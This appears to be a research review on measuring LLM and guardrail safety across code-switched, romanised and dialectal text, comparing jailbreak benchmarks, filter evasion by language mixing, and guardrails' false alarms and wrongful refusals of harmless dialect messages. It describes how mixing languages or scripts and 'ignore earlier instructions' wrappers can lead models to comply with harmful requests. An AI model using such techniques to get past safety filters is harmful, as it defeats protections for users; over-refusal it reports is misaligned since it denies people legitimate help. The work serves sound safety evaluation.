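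Hardly anyone writes to a chatbot in eight languages at once, so the results for two languages matter more to the developer. Yoo and colleagues varied the number of languages from two to ten for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The ASR rose with the number of languages, and even prompts in two languages produced more unsafe answers than prompts in one. They conclude that bilingual users may easily trigger unsafe answers by writing as they normally do.

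That conclusion needs more support. Ten languages form 45 pairs, of which only nine include English, and few people mix languages such as Korean and Swahili. Hindi was not among the ten. The average rate across all 45 pairs could be far from the rate for any pair that people commonly mix.

Yoo and colleagues also argue that "the inherent incompleteness of code-switching" eases concerns about how natural the queries sound. This would be reasonable if all mixtures were equally good, but the map experiment suggests that people, at least, react differently to different mixtures. Models also had trouble understanding the queries. GPT-3.5, for example, gave relevant replies to 94% of the English prompts but only 65% of the mixed ones. Because the queries test comprehension and safety together, their ASR may differ from the ASR on a mixture the model understands well.

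### Two benchmarks that disagree about romanised text

*Minionese* changes 385 AdvBench requests in four ways across 18 languages: plain translation, repeated translation, code-switching, and transliteration (writing a language in another script). Each request also has a harmless counterpart, for a total of 55,440 prompts. The paper tests three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To make a code-switched prompt, a program finds the words that differ between a harmful request and a matching harmless one. It translates only those words, into Yoruba for example, and leaves the rest in English. Someone trying to get past an English filter might write this way, but ordinary bilingual speakers have no reason to switch languages at exactly those words.

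Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82% of the mixed prompts in Yoruba and 85% in Zulu, compared with 100% and 97% of the full translations. For these two languages, mixing was therefore a less effective attack than full translation, although *Minionese* describes code-switching as the dominant attack in its lowest-resource group.

The transliteration results look worse for a developer with Hinglish users. Llama complied with 15% of the Hindi prompts in their usual script and 99% of the romanised ones. However, the benchmark counted a reply as compliance if an automated judge did not classify it as a refusal. A filter removed garbled replies by checking their language, characters and length, but a fluent reply that completely misread the request would still count. Qwen2.5-7B's Yoruba results also look suspicious. Its compliance rate was 75% for the translated prompts and 0% for the transliterated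 ones, even though Yoruba already uses Latin letters and romanising it should change little except the accent marks.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, found that romanisation made attacks less successful. Their benchmark has 45,216 prompts in twelve South Asian languages. They used a transliteration engine to romanise prompts and made a mixed version by combining lines in the native script with lines in Latin letters. Across twelve models, the average success rate was 75.5% in the native script, 41.6% in romanised text and 48.8% in the mixed version.

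Most of these successes involved no harmful request. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri took harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text and wrapped them in attack-style instructions, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. They counted compliance as a jailbreak, though they acknowledged that the underlying task was benign. When models could answer freely, the success rate on these tasks was about 100%, which mostly reflects their willingness to do harmless tasks.

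To compare scripts, IndicJR required models to state in a fixed format whether they were complying, refusing or abstaining, and counted malformed answers as abstaining. A model that could not read romanised Hindi might therefore look safer in IndicJR and less safe in *Minionese*, even if it behaved the same way in both. The two benchmarks also used different models and tasks, so a developer can't tell from them whether romanised spelling raises or lowers the rate of harmful answers.

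People spell the same word in several ways and drop vowels, while an engine tends to spell it consistently. People also change script in the middle of a sentence, but the mixed version of Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's benchmark changes it from line to line. These differences weaken their claim that the prompts capture authentic interaction patterns.

### How people write to chatbots

*Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where people commonly use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. They could write in any language and switch at any time.

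The students switched languages between turns and rarely mixed them within a message. Only 13 of their 479 messages, or 2.7%, contained more than one language, and 12 of those 13 included English. English dominated both conversations. When the topic changed from university to culture, the average share of messages in Spanish or the creole rose from 15% to 24%, but the change was not statistically significant in the full sample.

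If other users behave like this, most language mixing would happen between messages rather than within them. CSRT, *Minionese* and IndicJR would miss this, because they test single prompts. A developer would need test conversations that, for example, begin in English and move to Papiamentu before the harmful request.

The study probably understates mixing in some ways. The chatbot opened in English, then replied in the language of the student's latest message and never mixed languages itself. Geckt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people switched more when the chatbot did, so a product that replies in Hinglish may receive more Hinglish. The messages were also short, averaging about 6 to 11 words depending on the group and topic, which left little room to mix. Of the 64 people who started, 22 did not finish, and those who stayed knew they were in a study. Students on two Caribbean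 islands may also mix languages differently from Hindi speakers in Delhi.

In *OLA*, Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026) examined 335 WildChat conversations that mixed Korean and English and that people had started for their own purposes. They found two recurring patterns. In one, users inserted words from one language into a sentence in the other. In the other, they gave an instruction in one language about material in another, such as asking in Korean for edits to an English draft. Users specified the reply language in only 45 of the 335 conversations, about 13%.

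Oh and colleagues selected conversations that were already mixed, so this sample can show what mixing looks like but not how common it is. They also give no count for each pattern. Korean and English differ in script and word order, so the patterns may not match those of Taglish.

The instruction pattern matters for safety testing because the harmful part can be in either language. A user might paste an abusive English message and ask in Hindi for a reply, or write an abusive request in Hindi about an innocent English text. A program that swaps words inside one sentence doesn't create either case.

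No comparable study of chatbot logs seems to exist for Hinglish, Taglish or Arabizi. Far more material is available from social media, but Bush and colleagues point out that public posts have an audience, and that writers use language partly to show that audience who they are. People may mix languages less, or differently, in a private chat, so a developer can't assume that the mixing rate in Hinglish tweets applies to chatbot conversations.

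### Which generated mixtures sound natural

Generated text can still be useful if native speakers find it natural. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of generating mixed-language text. They had GPT-5.2 turn English trivia questions into mixtures of English and another language. The resulting dataset, CodeMixQA, has 16 variants, counting native and romanised spelling separately for four South Asian languages.

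Native speakers rated the naturalness of samples on a scale from 1 to 5. The table also gives the average score of eleven models on the questions, which was 16.9 for the original English.

| Instruction to the generator | All variants | Hindi, native script | Hindi, romanised | French | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.93 | 4.54 | 3.22 | 14.4 |
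| Switch wherever it sounds natural | 3.68 | 4.76 | 4.31 | 2.48 | 14.6 |
| Switch at random | 3.53 | 4.74 | 4.10 | 2.34 | 14.5 |
| Keep English grammar | 2.99 | 4.38 | 3.89 | 1.09 | 14.9 |

Mixed text that used the other language's grammar was the most natural on average, and text that used English grammar was the least. *Minionese* produces something close to the least natural kind when it puts a few foreign words into an English sentence. Models did slightly better on these least natural questions, so a model's success at understanding a mixture is not good evidence that people would write it.

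The choice of method mattered much less for Hindi than for French. Even random switching scored 4.74 for Hindi in its native script, so a developer might get usable Hinglish from a simple generator. Comparing methods within a language is safer than comparing languages, because different people rated each language and some may have been more generous than others.

Raters scored romanised Hinglish somewhat lower than the native-script version, possibly because of how the program spelled the words. They also said that romanised text dominates informal writing, so a developer who chose the higher-rated version would be testing the less common script.

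Developers can't yet rely on a program to check whether mixed text sounds natural. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of research on mixed text and speech, reports that the quality of generated text varies by language pair and that automatic metrics are unreliable on mixed text. Developers should therefore ask Hinglish speakers to rate a sample and say whether they would type such messages to a chatbot. Ratings of trivia questions also can't show whether harmful requests generated in the same way would sound natural.

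### Mixed prompts that people wrote

Prompts written by human red-teamers lack the patterns of machine-generated prompts, but they are not strictly natural text, because people write them to cause failures. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. Participants wrote prompts for image generators in whatever language they preferred and submitted 26,139 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a harmful image.

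Rastogi and colleagues then tested whether mixing languages helped prompts get past text filters. They used Google Translate to turn the non-English parts of mixed prompts into English, and ran the filters on both versions. The table shows the share of prompts with each combination of results.

| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Passed when mixed, flagged in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
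| Flagged when mixed, passed in English | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged only 5.46% of the English prompts. It passed the mixed-language versions of about 39% of those, a small share (2.13%) of all prompts. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing languages can get prompts past filters.

The filters also flagged mixed prompts that had passed in English, almost as often as the reverse. ShieldGemma flagged 4.90% of the mixed prompts, and about 32% of those had passed in English. Its overall flag rate was only 0.56 percentage points lower for mixed prompts, and Perspective's was 0.30 points lower. Mixing changed which prompts the filters flagged much more than how many. Some changes may be due to Google Translate errors, and a flag does not prove that a prompt is harmful. One prompt about a man holding a rope passed in English but was flagged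 when it used the Hausa word for rope.

The small change in the total is encouraging for a forecast, but it may hide important failures. A filter that misses a threat and wrongly flags a request for a picture of a rope has the same total as one that catches the threat and allows the rope request. The results also come from filters that read image prompts, so they don't show how often a chatbot would answer a mixed-language request unsafely.

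### Measuring the mismatch

The code-mixing index gives a quick check on whether a benchmark mixes languages about as heavily as real users do. *IndicTalk* (2026), a generated collection of mixed conversations, credits it to Das and Gambäck (2014). For each message, the formula is:

index = 100 × (1 − largest language's tokens / language-bearing tokens)

Language-bearing tokens are words that belong to a language, as opposed to numbers or emojis. A message in one language scores 0. A message with six Hindi words and two English ones scores 100 × (1 − 6/8) = 25, and a message with ten words, each in a different language, scores 100 × (1 − 1/10) = 90.

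A message in two languages can't score above 50, because one of them must account for at least half the words. A CSRT query in which English is the largest language, at its average share of 20.9%, scores about 79, which no Hinglish message could reach. The native-script versions of *IndicTalk* average 37.81, which is within the range possible for two languages, but real users may still mix less than that.

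A benchmark can have the same average score as a company's messages and still mix languages differently. If half of the company's messages score 0 and the other half score 50, the average is 25, the same as for a benchmark in which every prompt scores 25. The developer should compare the full distribution of scores, beginning with the share of messages that score 0. In the Caribbean study, about 97% of messages would score 0, even though many students used more than one language. The developer also has to count how often the main language changes from one message to the next, because the scores for individual messages don't measure this.

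Unlike the index, the switch-point fraction reflects where the switches occur. It divides the number of switches by the number of boundaries between words. The table shows four patterns for an eight-word message, with H for a Hindi word and E for an English one.

| Pattern | Code-mixing index | Switches | Switch-point fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H H H H H H E E | 25 | 1 | 0.14 |
| H E H H H E H H | 25 | 4 | 0.57 |
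| E E E E E E H H | 25 | 1 | 0.14 |
| H E H E H E H E | 50 | 7 | 1.00 |

Some papers add the switches to the index itself. With the formula used by Winata and colleagues, the first pattern scores 37.5 and the second 75, on the same scale of 100. A developer who takes a score from a paper should check which formula produced it.

Neither measure identifies the matrix language. The first and third patterns have the same scores, but the grammar is probably Hindi in one and English in the other. The measures also don't account for spelling or script, so "bhut bdiya" and "bahut badhiya" get the same scores.

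Script can still distort the index if a program uses it to identify languages. *COMI-LINGUA* gives an example sentence with seven English words and four Hindi words, but two of the English words, "office" and "traffic", are written in Hindi script. If they count as English, the sentence scores 36. If a program counts them as Hindi because of their script, Hindi has the most words and the score is 45.

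Small details like these can change how a model responds. Oh and colleagues found that models were more likely to reply in Korean when an English-framed prompt ended with a Korean word, even though people expected an English reply. Their test did not measure safety, but it shows that two prompts with the same index can get different responses. A developer who generates Hinglish prompts should therefore match real messages on script, matrix language and the position of switches as well as on the index.

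## Dialect: false alarms, missed harm and biased labels

A benchmark of only harmful Singlish prompts can't measure how often a system flags or refuses harmless ones. Researchers have studied such false alarms most closely in African American English (AAE), starting with toxicity detectors for tweets. They trace many of the errors to how people labelled the training data.

The bias arises in three steps:

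1. Annotators see a tweet without knowing who wrote it. They read its grammar, swearing or in-group words as hostile and label it offensive.
2. A classifier trained on these labels picks up the link between the dialect's features and the label.
3. A platform runs the classifier on everyone's posts, and it flags harmless posts that have the same features.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that the Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic, though speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

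*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a detector may learn and amplify a link between AAE and abuse even when every label is correct. For instance, if researchers collect tweets by searching for swear words, most of the AAE tweets they find may really be offensive, and the detector can learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse.

### False alarms on tweets

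Sap and colleagues examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets, from 2017 and 2018. They estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing model, trained on geolocated tweets and census data, that separates African American English (AAE) from "white-aligned" English. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 set and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the 2018 set.

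They then trained a classifier on each set. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the 2017 classifier classified 46.3% of the AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. Not all of these are false alarms, because the set has a separate label for hate speech, and the figures seem to include hateful tweets that the classifier marked as only offensive.

The same classifier missed 1.1% of the offensive or hateful AAE tweets and 7.9% of the white-aligned ones, so a test on harmful tweets alone would have made it look like it worked better for AAE speakers.

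Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used the same dialect model but more training sets. They trained simple classifiers, which relied on words and short phrases, on five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran the classifiers on random samples from 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote "black-aligned" English and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. The table shows how often the classifiers assigned six of the negative labels.

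| Training set | Label | Black-aligned (%) | White-aligned (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson et al., 2017 | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Davidson et al., 2017 | Hate | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Founta et al., 2018 | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Founta et al., 2018 | Hate | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Golbeck et al., 2017 | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

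Racism in the Waseem and Hovy set was the only label assigned significantly more often to white-aligned tweets, and the classifier trained on that set rarely assigned it.

### Whether the tweets were really more offensive

These ratios do not prove bias by themselves, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse and the black-aligned ones might have contained more of it. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a real difference. The dialect model adds to the problem. It relies on words, so it may class a tweet as AAE partly because of the swear words that a detector flags.

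Davidson and colleagues tried to address this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. They chose the reclaimed form of the n-word, which was fifteen times as common in the black-aligned tweets, and a common sexist insult. Most of the disparities persisted but shrank, and some reversed.

This support is weaker than it seems because the classifiers trained on the 2017 and 2018 sets gave a negative label to nearly every tweet containing either word, whoever wrote it. The two groups differed mainly in which negative label they received. Still, the 2017 classifier gave a negative label to 22.2% of all black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones. The two words account for at most about a quarter of that gap, since they appeared in at most 4% of the black-aligned tweets.

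The base-rate objection applies less to the error rates that Sap and colleagues measured, because they calculated these rates only from tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. A larger share of offensive tweets in one dialect would not by itself raise these rates. But the rates depend on the annotators' labels, which may be biased.

Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the labels. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. The researchers showed one group only the text, showed another the tweet's estimated dialect as well, and prompted a third to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for the AAE tweets.

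| Question | Text only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All these differences from the text-only group are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. Every group rated the same tweets, so differences in true offensiveness can't explain the results. This is the strongest evidence that some labels reflect annotators' lack of information about the speaker.

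The experiment does not show which labels are right. Sap and colleagues note that workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, and that 75% of the workers were white. Ratings of the same tweets by AAE speakers would have been a better standard.

Labels depend on annotators' beliefs as well as the information they are given. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers that Sabadin and colleagues cite, found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on these annotators' labels would learn to flag Black speakers and miss abuse aimed at them.

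### Why debiasing the classifier left most of the gap

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether a developer could remove the bias without collecting new labels. They trained a stronger classifier, RoBERTa-large, on the 2018 tweets and tried several automatic methods. One discourages the classifier from relying on dialect. Others keep only a third of the training tweets, such as those hardest to classify, to try to remove misleading shortcuts.

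They also tried changing the labels. They took AAE tweets labelled toxic, used GPT-3 to rewrite them in white-aligned English, and relabelled a tweet as harmless if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

The table gives the false-alarm rate on AAE tweets and the share flagged in a separate collection of tweets by users who had reported their race.

| Method | False alarms on AAE (%) | Flagged, Black authors (%) | Flagged, white authors (%) | Gap (points) |
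|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Discourage use of dialect | 16.1 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Keep the hardest third | 13.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Change labels | 12.7 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 3.7 |

Keeping the hardest tweets reduced false alarms on AAE but left the gap between authors almost unchanged. Changing the labels worked best, though more than two thirds of the gap remained. The other methods probably failed because they leave the labels unchanged. If annotators labelled a harmless tweet toxic, the classifier still has to classify it as toxic to score well.

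The relabelling was only a demonstration. The researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50, and they warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice. GPT-3's rewrites sometimes removed the swearing as well as the dialect, which makes a text more likely to be labelled harmless.

The classifier's F1 score also fell after relabelling, from 92.3 to 91.6. But the test tweets had the same kind of biased labels as the original training tweets, so part of the drop may come from correct classifications that were scored as errors. A developer who tests a repaired filter against old labels could reject it for this reason.

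### Guardrails, judges and chatbots

Developers now often screen messages with a guardrail, a model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Recent tests suggest that some guardrails still raise false alarms on in-group language, while chatbots' refusals may follow a different pattern.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version. They compared harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies condemning it, with hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. The smallest guardrail, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, flagged 52% of the harmless English sentences that used a reclaimed slur. The table gives results for the two larger guardrails on all the sentences.

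| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Romanised Hindi | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guardrails had their lowest false-alarm rate in romanised Hindi, where they also missed the most hate. Reporting only false alarms would make Hindi speakers look the best served, just as testing only harmful tweets would have made AAE speakers look better served in the 2017 data.

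Two of the paper's authors work for a company that builds moderation systems, but the test sentences are public and anyone can run the open models. A greater limitation is that the guardrails are designed to screen requests to a chatbot, not hateful statements. The test also treats Arabic as one language, so it can't show how the guardrails handle Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic.

False alarms also affect people who merely mention a group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that guardrails over-flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans, and that human raters would have kept 91.3% of the content a guardrail flagged. These findings concern identity words, not dialect, but a filter that reacts to single words would make both errors.

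In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found the opposite of the old pattern in two open chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. They asked the models to respond to 2,219 text openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user stated an identity, such as "I'm Black Male", and in others the instruction was in AAE or Singlish. Stating a Black identity raised refusals, but the dialect instructions cut them to almost zero. Replies to the dialect instructions were also more negative in tone, especially about politics and religion.

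The Wikipedia openings are not harmful requests, so fewer refusals mostly mean fewer false alarms, although Haq and Saldías call the drop in refusals a "dialect jailbreak". The study doesn't show that the models would help a Singlish speaker commit fraud. It also used only one instruction per dialect, and both instructions added a request for help that was missing from the plain English control. That addition may account for some of the effect.

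Language models that judge toxicity can seem fair because they rate dialects consistently, even when they often disagree with human raters. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small models on 60 mostly synthetic language varieties, including nine of Arabic and eleven of English. The models' "dialectal consistency" averaged 96.2%, but they agreed with human toxicity ratings only 49.2% of the time.

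The consistency score compares a judge's accuracy on a standard variety with its accuracy on each dialect. A judge that makes ten false alarms in the dialect and ten misses in the standard variety is equally accurate in both, so it gets a perfect consistency score. The ratings also came from the English originals, so they may not fit the translations.

Evidence for Indian and Nigerian English is less direct. In HateDay, detectors' scores on real tweets differed greatly among countries that tweet mostly in English, but those results do not show how often a guardrail would flag a harmless chatbot request in Nigerian English.

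### RabakBench, a partly natural Singlish test

RabakBench, the Singlish benchmark by Chua and colleagues, is closer to the developer's problem than AAE tweets are. It begins with 1,341 Singlish texts: comments from Singaporean web forums, template-based variants of such comments, and texts that a language model wrote to fool existing guardrails. None of these three groups makes up more than 41% of the texts, so most of them are reworked or machine-written.

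The template step can change a comment's message as well as its form. One published template has a language model write five new statements with a similar tone but a different message. The template includes a list of suggested insults and slurs and an instruction not to use proper grammar. Texts made this way may share a small vocabulary of insults, a dataset artifact that a guardrail could use to spot them.

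Language models also did most of the labelling. Chua and colleagues had six trained Singlish speakers label 50 examples, then chose the three models that agreed with them most closely. Those models labelled the rest by majority vote. Each model agreed substantially with the human consensus, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.68 to 0.72. But 50 examples are few for six categories of harm, and the models could all misread the same rarer slang.

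GPT-4o mini then translated all the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, guided by examples that language experts had checked. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish original. The Tamil results therefore describe translated Singlish, not what Tamil speakers in Singapore write.

Chua and colleagues tested 13 guardrails and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The table shows some of the results.

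| Guardrail | Singlish F1 (%) | Tamil F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock | 66.5 | 0.6 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 1.0 |

The systems with the lowest Tamil scores caught almost no unsafe Tamil text. Chua and colleagues also contrast WildGuard's score of 86.1% on standard English benchmarks with its average of 47.3% on RabakBench. Most of that drop comes from the translated texts, since WildGuard scored 78.9% on Singlish.

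The ranking is not quite fair. The machine-written attacks targeted five guardrails, and four of these are among the 13 ranked, which puts them at a disadvantage. gpt-oss-safeguard, on the other hand, received RabakBench's definitions of harm as its instructions, while the other systems applied their own policies.

F1 is also a poor measure of false alarms here, because 76.6% of the texts are unsafe. A guardrail that flagged every text would score 86.8%, higher than the best average of any real system (82.3%). Suppose one hypothetical guardrail catches 67% of the unsafe texts and flags 5% of the harmless ones, while another catches 83% and flags 85%. Both would have an F1 of about 79%, close to Qwen3Guard's Singlish score, but the second would be unusable for ordinary Singlish speakers.

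Chua and colleagues report a false alarm in which most of the guardrails treated "jump down MRT track" as a serious sign of self-harm. Singaporeans use the phrase, which refers to the city's rail network, to express frustration. If the researchers published each guardrail's false-alarm rate on the harmless texts in RabakBench, readers could see how common such errors are.

### Dialect text made by rules

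Researchers can avoid paying dialect writers by using a program to convert standard English into dialect. The best-known tool, Multi-VALUE, inserts grammatical features from an atlas that records 235 features across 51 varieties of English. Its makers asked speakers of several dialects, including Indian English and AAE, whether the output was grammatical. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends such tools to auditors, with reservations.

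Synthetic dialect sentences can be grammatical but unlike anything people would write. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that Multi-VALUE applies each rule with a set probability, which may not match real usage. The program also needs sentences that its rules can change. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) applied dialect markers from spoken conversation to machine-written prose, where the rules fitted only 22% to 62% as often as in real dialect text. For the dialect of Jeolla, a region of South Korea, the rates were 5.4% in the machine-written prose and 23.2% in real dialect text. Applying every rule wherever possible did not close the gap, because the list of markers was too short.

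In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on both rule-generated and human-written AAE. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. For the rule-generated test, they converted the answers in an existing benchmark into AAE. All 17 models scored the standard versions higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations.

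The human-written test used 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, and standard English translations of them by humans. In this test, nine of the 17 models significantly preferred the AAE text, six preferred the standard text, and two showed no clear preference. A developer who had only the rule-generated results would have concluded that all 17 models were biased against AAE.

The two sets differ in more than who wrote the dialect. The rule-generated set contains answers to prompts, while the human-written set contains tweets scored without a prompt. A program converted standard text into AAE for the rule-generated set, but most of the human-written pairs began as AAE tweets that were rewritten into the standard version. Some models may simply prefer text that has not been rewritten, whatever its dialect. AAE speakers rated part of the conversion method only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

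*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites two earlier studies as evidence that synthetic AAE underestimates the effects of real dialect. Apparently, synthetic dialect can either overstate or understate these effects, and the same is true of translated prompts.

Language models may produce more convincing dialect than rule-based conversion does. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans judged machine-written African American English (AAE) to be roughly on par with human-written AAE on many linguistic measures. Machine-written AAE is therefore useful for drafts, but a guardrail may still respond to it differently than to human-written AAE.

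### A test of both errors

To find out whether its filter treats Singlish speakers fairly, the developer needs harmless and harmful texts in both Singlish and standard English. A practical design has four steps:

1. Singlish speakers write harmless messages they might really send, including swearing, friendly insults and local exaggerations. For each, they write a harmful message with as much of the same wording as possible. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is harmless from a sibling planning a surprise but alarming from an unknown adult, so some pairs need to state who is speaking.
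2. The writers produce a standard English version of each message. For half of the pairs they start with standard English and then write the Singlish, so that the rewritten text is not always in the same variety.
3. Other Singlish speakers label every message without seeing the intended label. They know the dialect and any stated context, and the developer keeps a record of their disagreements.
4. The developer runs the filter on all the messages and reports the false-positive rate (harmless messages flagged) and the false-negative rate (harmful messages missed) separately for each variety.

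The results might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| Error | Singlish | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 14% | 4% |
| False negatives | 5% | 9% |

A benchmark with only harmful prompts would produce only the second row, which makes Singlish speakers look better protected. The first row shows that they also get more than three times as many false alarms. Lowering the filter's sensitivity would reduce false alarms but miss more harm, so the developer should also check how well the filter's scores separate harmful from harmless messages in each variety. Individual speakers' accuracy on the same messages gives a realistic target. To test the chatbot instead of the filter, the developer can run the same messages through it and count wrongful refusals and unsafe answers.

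These rates can be used to compare varieties but not to forecast how many people will encounter an error, because the matched messages are deliberately hard and most real Singlish messages are much easier to classify. Forecasting false alarms requires a random sample of harmless messages from real use, labelled by the same kind of speakers.

The test also needs enough messages to detect a difference between varieties. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that about 200 messages per variety give an 80% chance of detecting a variety with a 20% error rate when the usual rate is 10%. The test needs that many harmless messages and that many harmful ones, so two varieties need about 800 in total. Detecting a five-point difference takes about four times as many.

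Small samples can also make varieties appear to differ in error rate when they don't. In the same researchers' simulations of ten varieties with 100 messages each, the best and worst measured error rates differed by 9.2 points on average, although every variety's true error rate was 10%. A developer that adds Hinglish, Taglish and several kinds of Arabic to the test should therefore compare the largest gap it measures with the gap that chance alone would produce.

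## Scoring responses across languages

The developer's Singlish and Hinglish tests still depend on how a judge scores each response. A judge that only decides whether an answer is unsafe groups refusals with responses in which the model misread the request, answered a different question or produced broken text, even though only the refusals show a working safeguard.

A weak model can therefore look safe in a language it barely handles. Its attack success rate (ASR) is roughly the product of two shares:

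ASR = share of requests understood × share of understood requests answered unsafely

The table uses illustrative numbers to compare two versions of a model on harmful Hinglish requests. It assumes that a model either refuses or complies with each request it understands.

| Version | Understood | Unsafe among understood | ASR | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 40% | 12% | 18% |
| New | 90% | 25% | 22.5% | 67.5% |

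The new version understands Hinglish better and refuses more reliably, but its attack success rate almost doubles. The old version's 12% is correct, since a garbled reply doesn't help anyone commit fraud. But a forecast based on it fails once the developer improves the model's Hinglish. Until then, Hinglish speakers also get garbled replies to harmless questions.

Among non-harmful answers, misunderstanding and broken text can outnumber genuine refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Genuine refusals made up 40.0% of the answers. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to give a usable answer.

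### Refused, jailbroken or deflected

*TukaBench* makes this distinction for seven African languages. It extends an English list of 100 harmful prompts with human-corrected translations and versions adapted to African settings. It also adds 343 prompts by writers in Nigeria, which translators adapted for each language. GPT-4.1 labels each response as jailbroken (it does what the harmful request asked), refused, or deflected (neither, usually because the model seems not to have understood the prompt).

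Across the 16 models in the main results, the average ASR was similar in English (15.8%) and the African languages (17.2%), but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. In the most extreme case, GPT-3.5's refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8%, although its ASR was slightly lower in the African languages than in English.

Native speakers also labelled responses from five models to the same 50 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The last column gives the jailbroken share of the responses that were not deflections.

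| Language | Refused (%) | Jailbroken (%) | Deflected (%) | Jailbroken, without deflections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 32 |
| Hausa | 42.8 | 47.6 | 9.6 | 53 |
| Chichewa | 36.4 | 41.6 | 22.0 | 53 |
| Yoruba | 26.8 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 56 |
| Igbo | 26.8 | 22.0 | 51.2 | 45 |
| Amharic | 15.2 | 21.6 | 63.2 | 59 |

Amharic has the lowest ASR of the six languages, but the highest when deflections are excluded. The last column doesn't predict how a model would respond if it understood every request, because the requests it understands now may be simpler than the others. It does show that refusals contribute little to the low Amharic ASR.

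On the African-written prompts in Amharic, deflections fell from 50.2% with Grok-3 to 27.4% with Grok-4.3, while the ASR rose from 13.1% to 18.4% and refusals rose from 36.7% to 54.2%. Among responses that were not deflections, the jailbroken share stayed at about a quarter, so the higher ASR came from better comprehension, not weaker safeguards. In the other African languages tested on both models, the ASR on these prompts fell.

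Mixing English into the African-language prompts also reduced deflections but didn't consistently raise the ASR. A model may likewise understand a Hinglish prompt better than a fully Hindi one, but the developer can't tell in advance whether that will lead to refusals or to unsafe answers.

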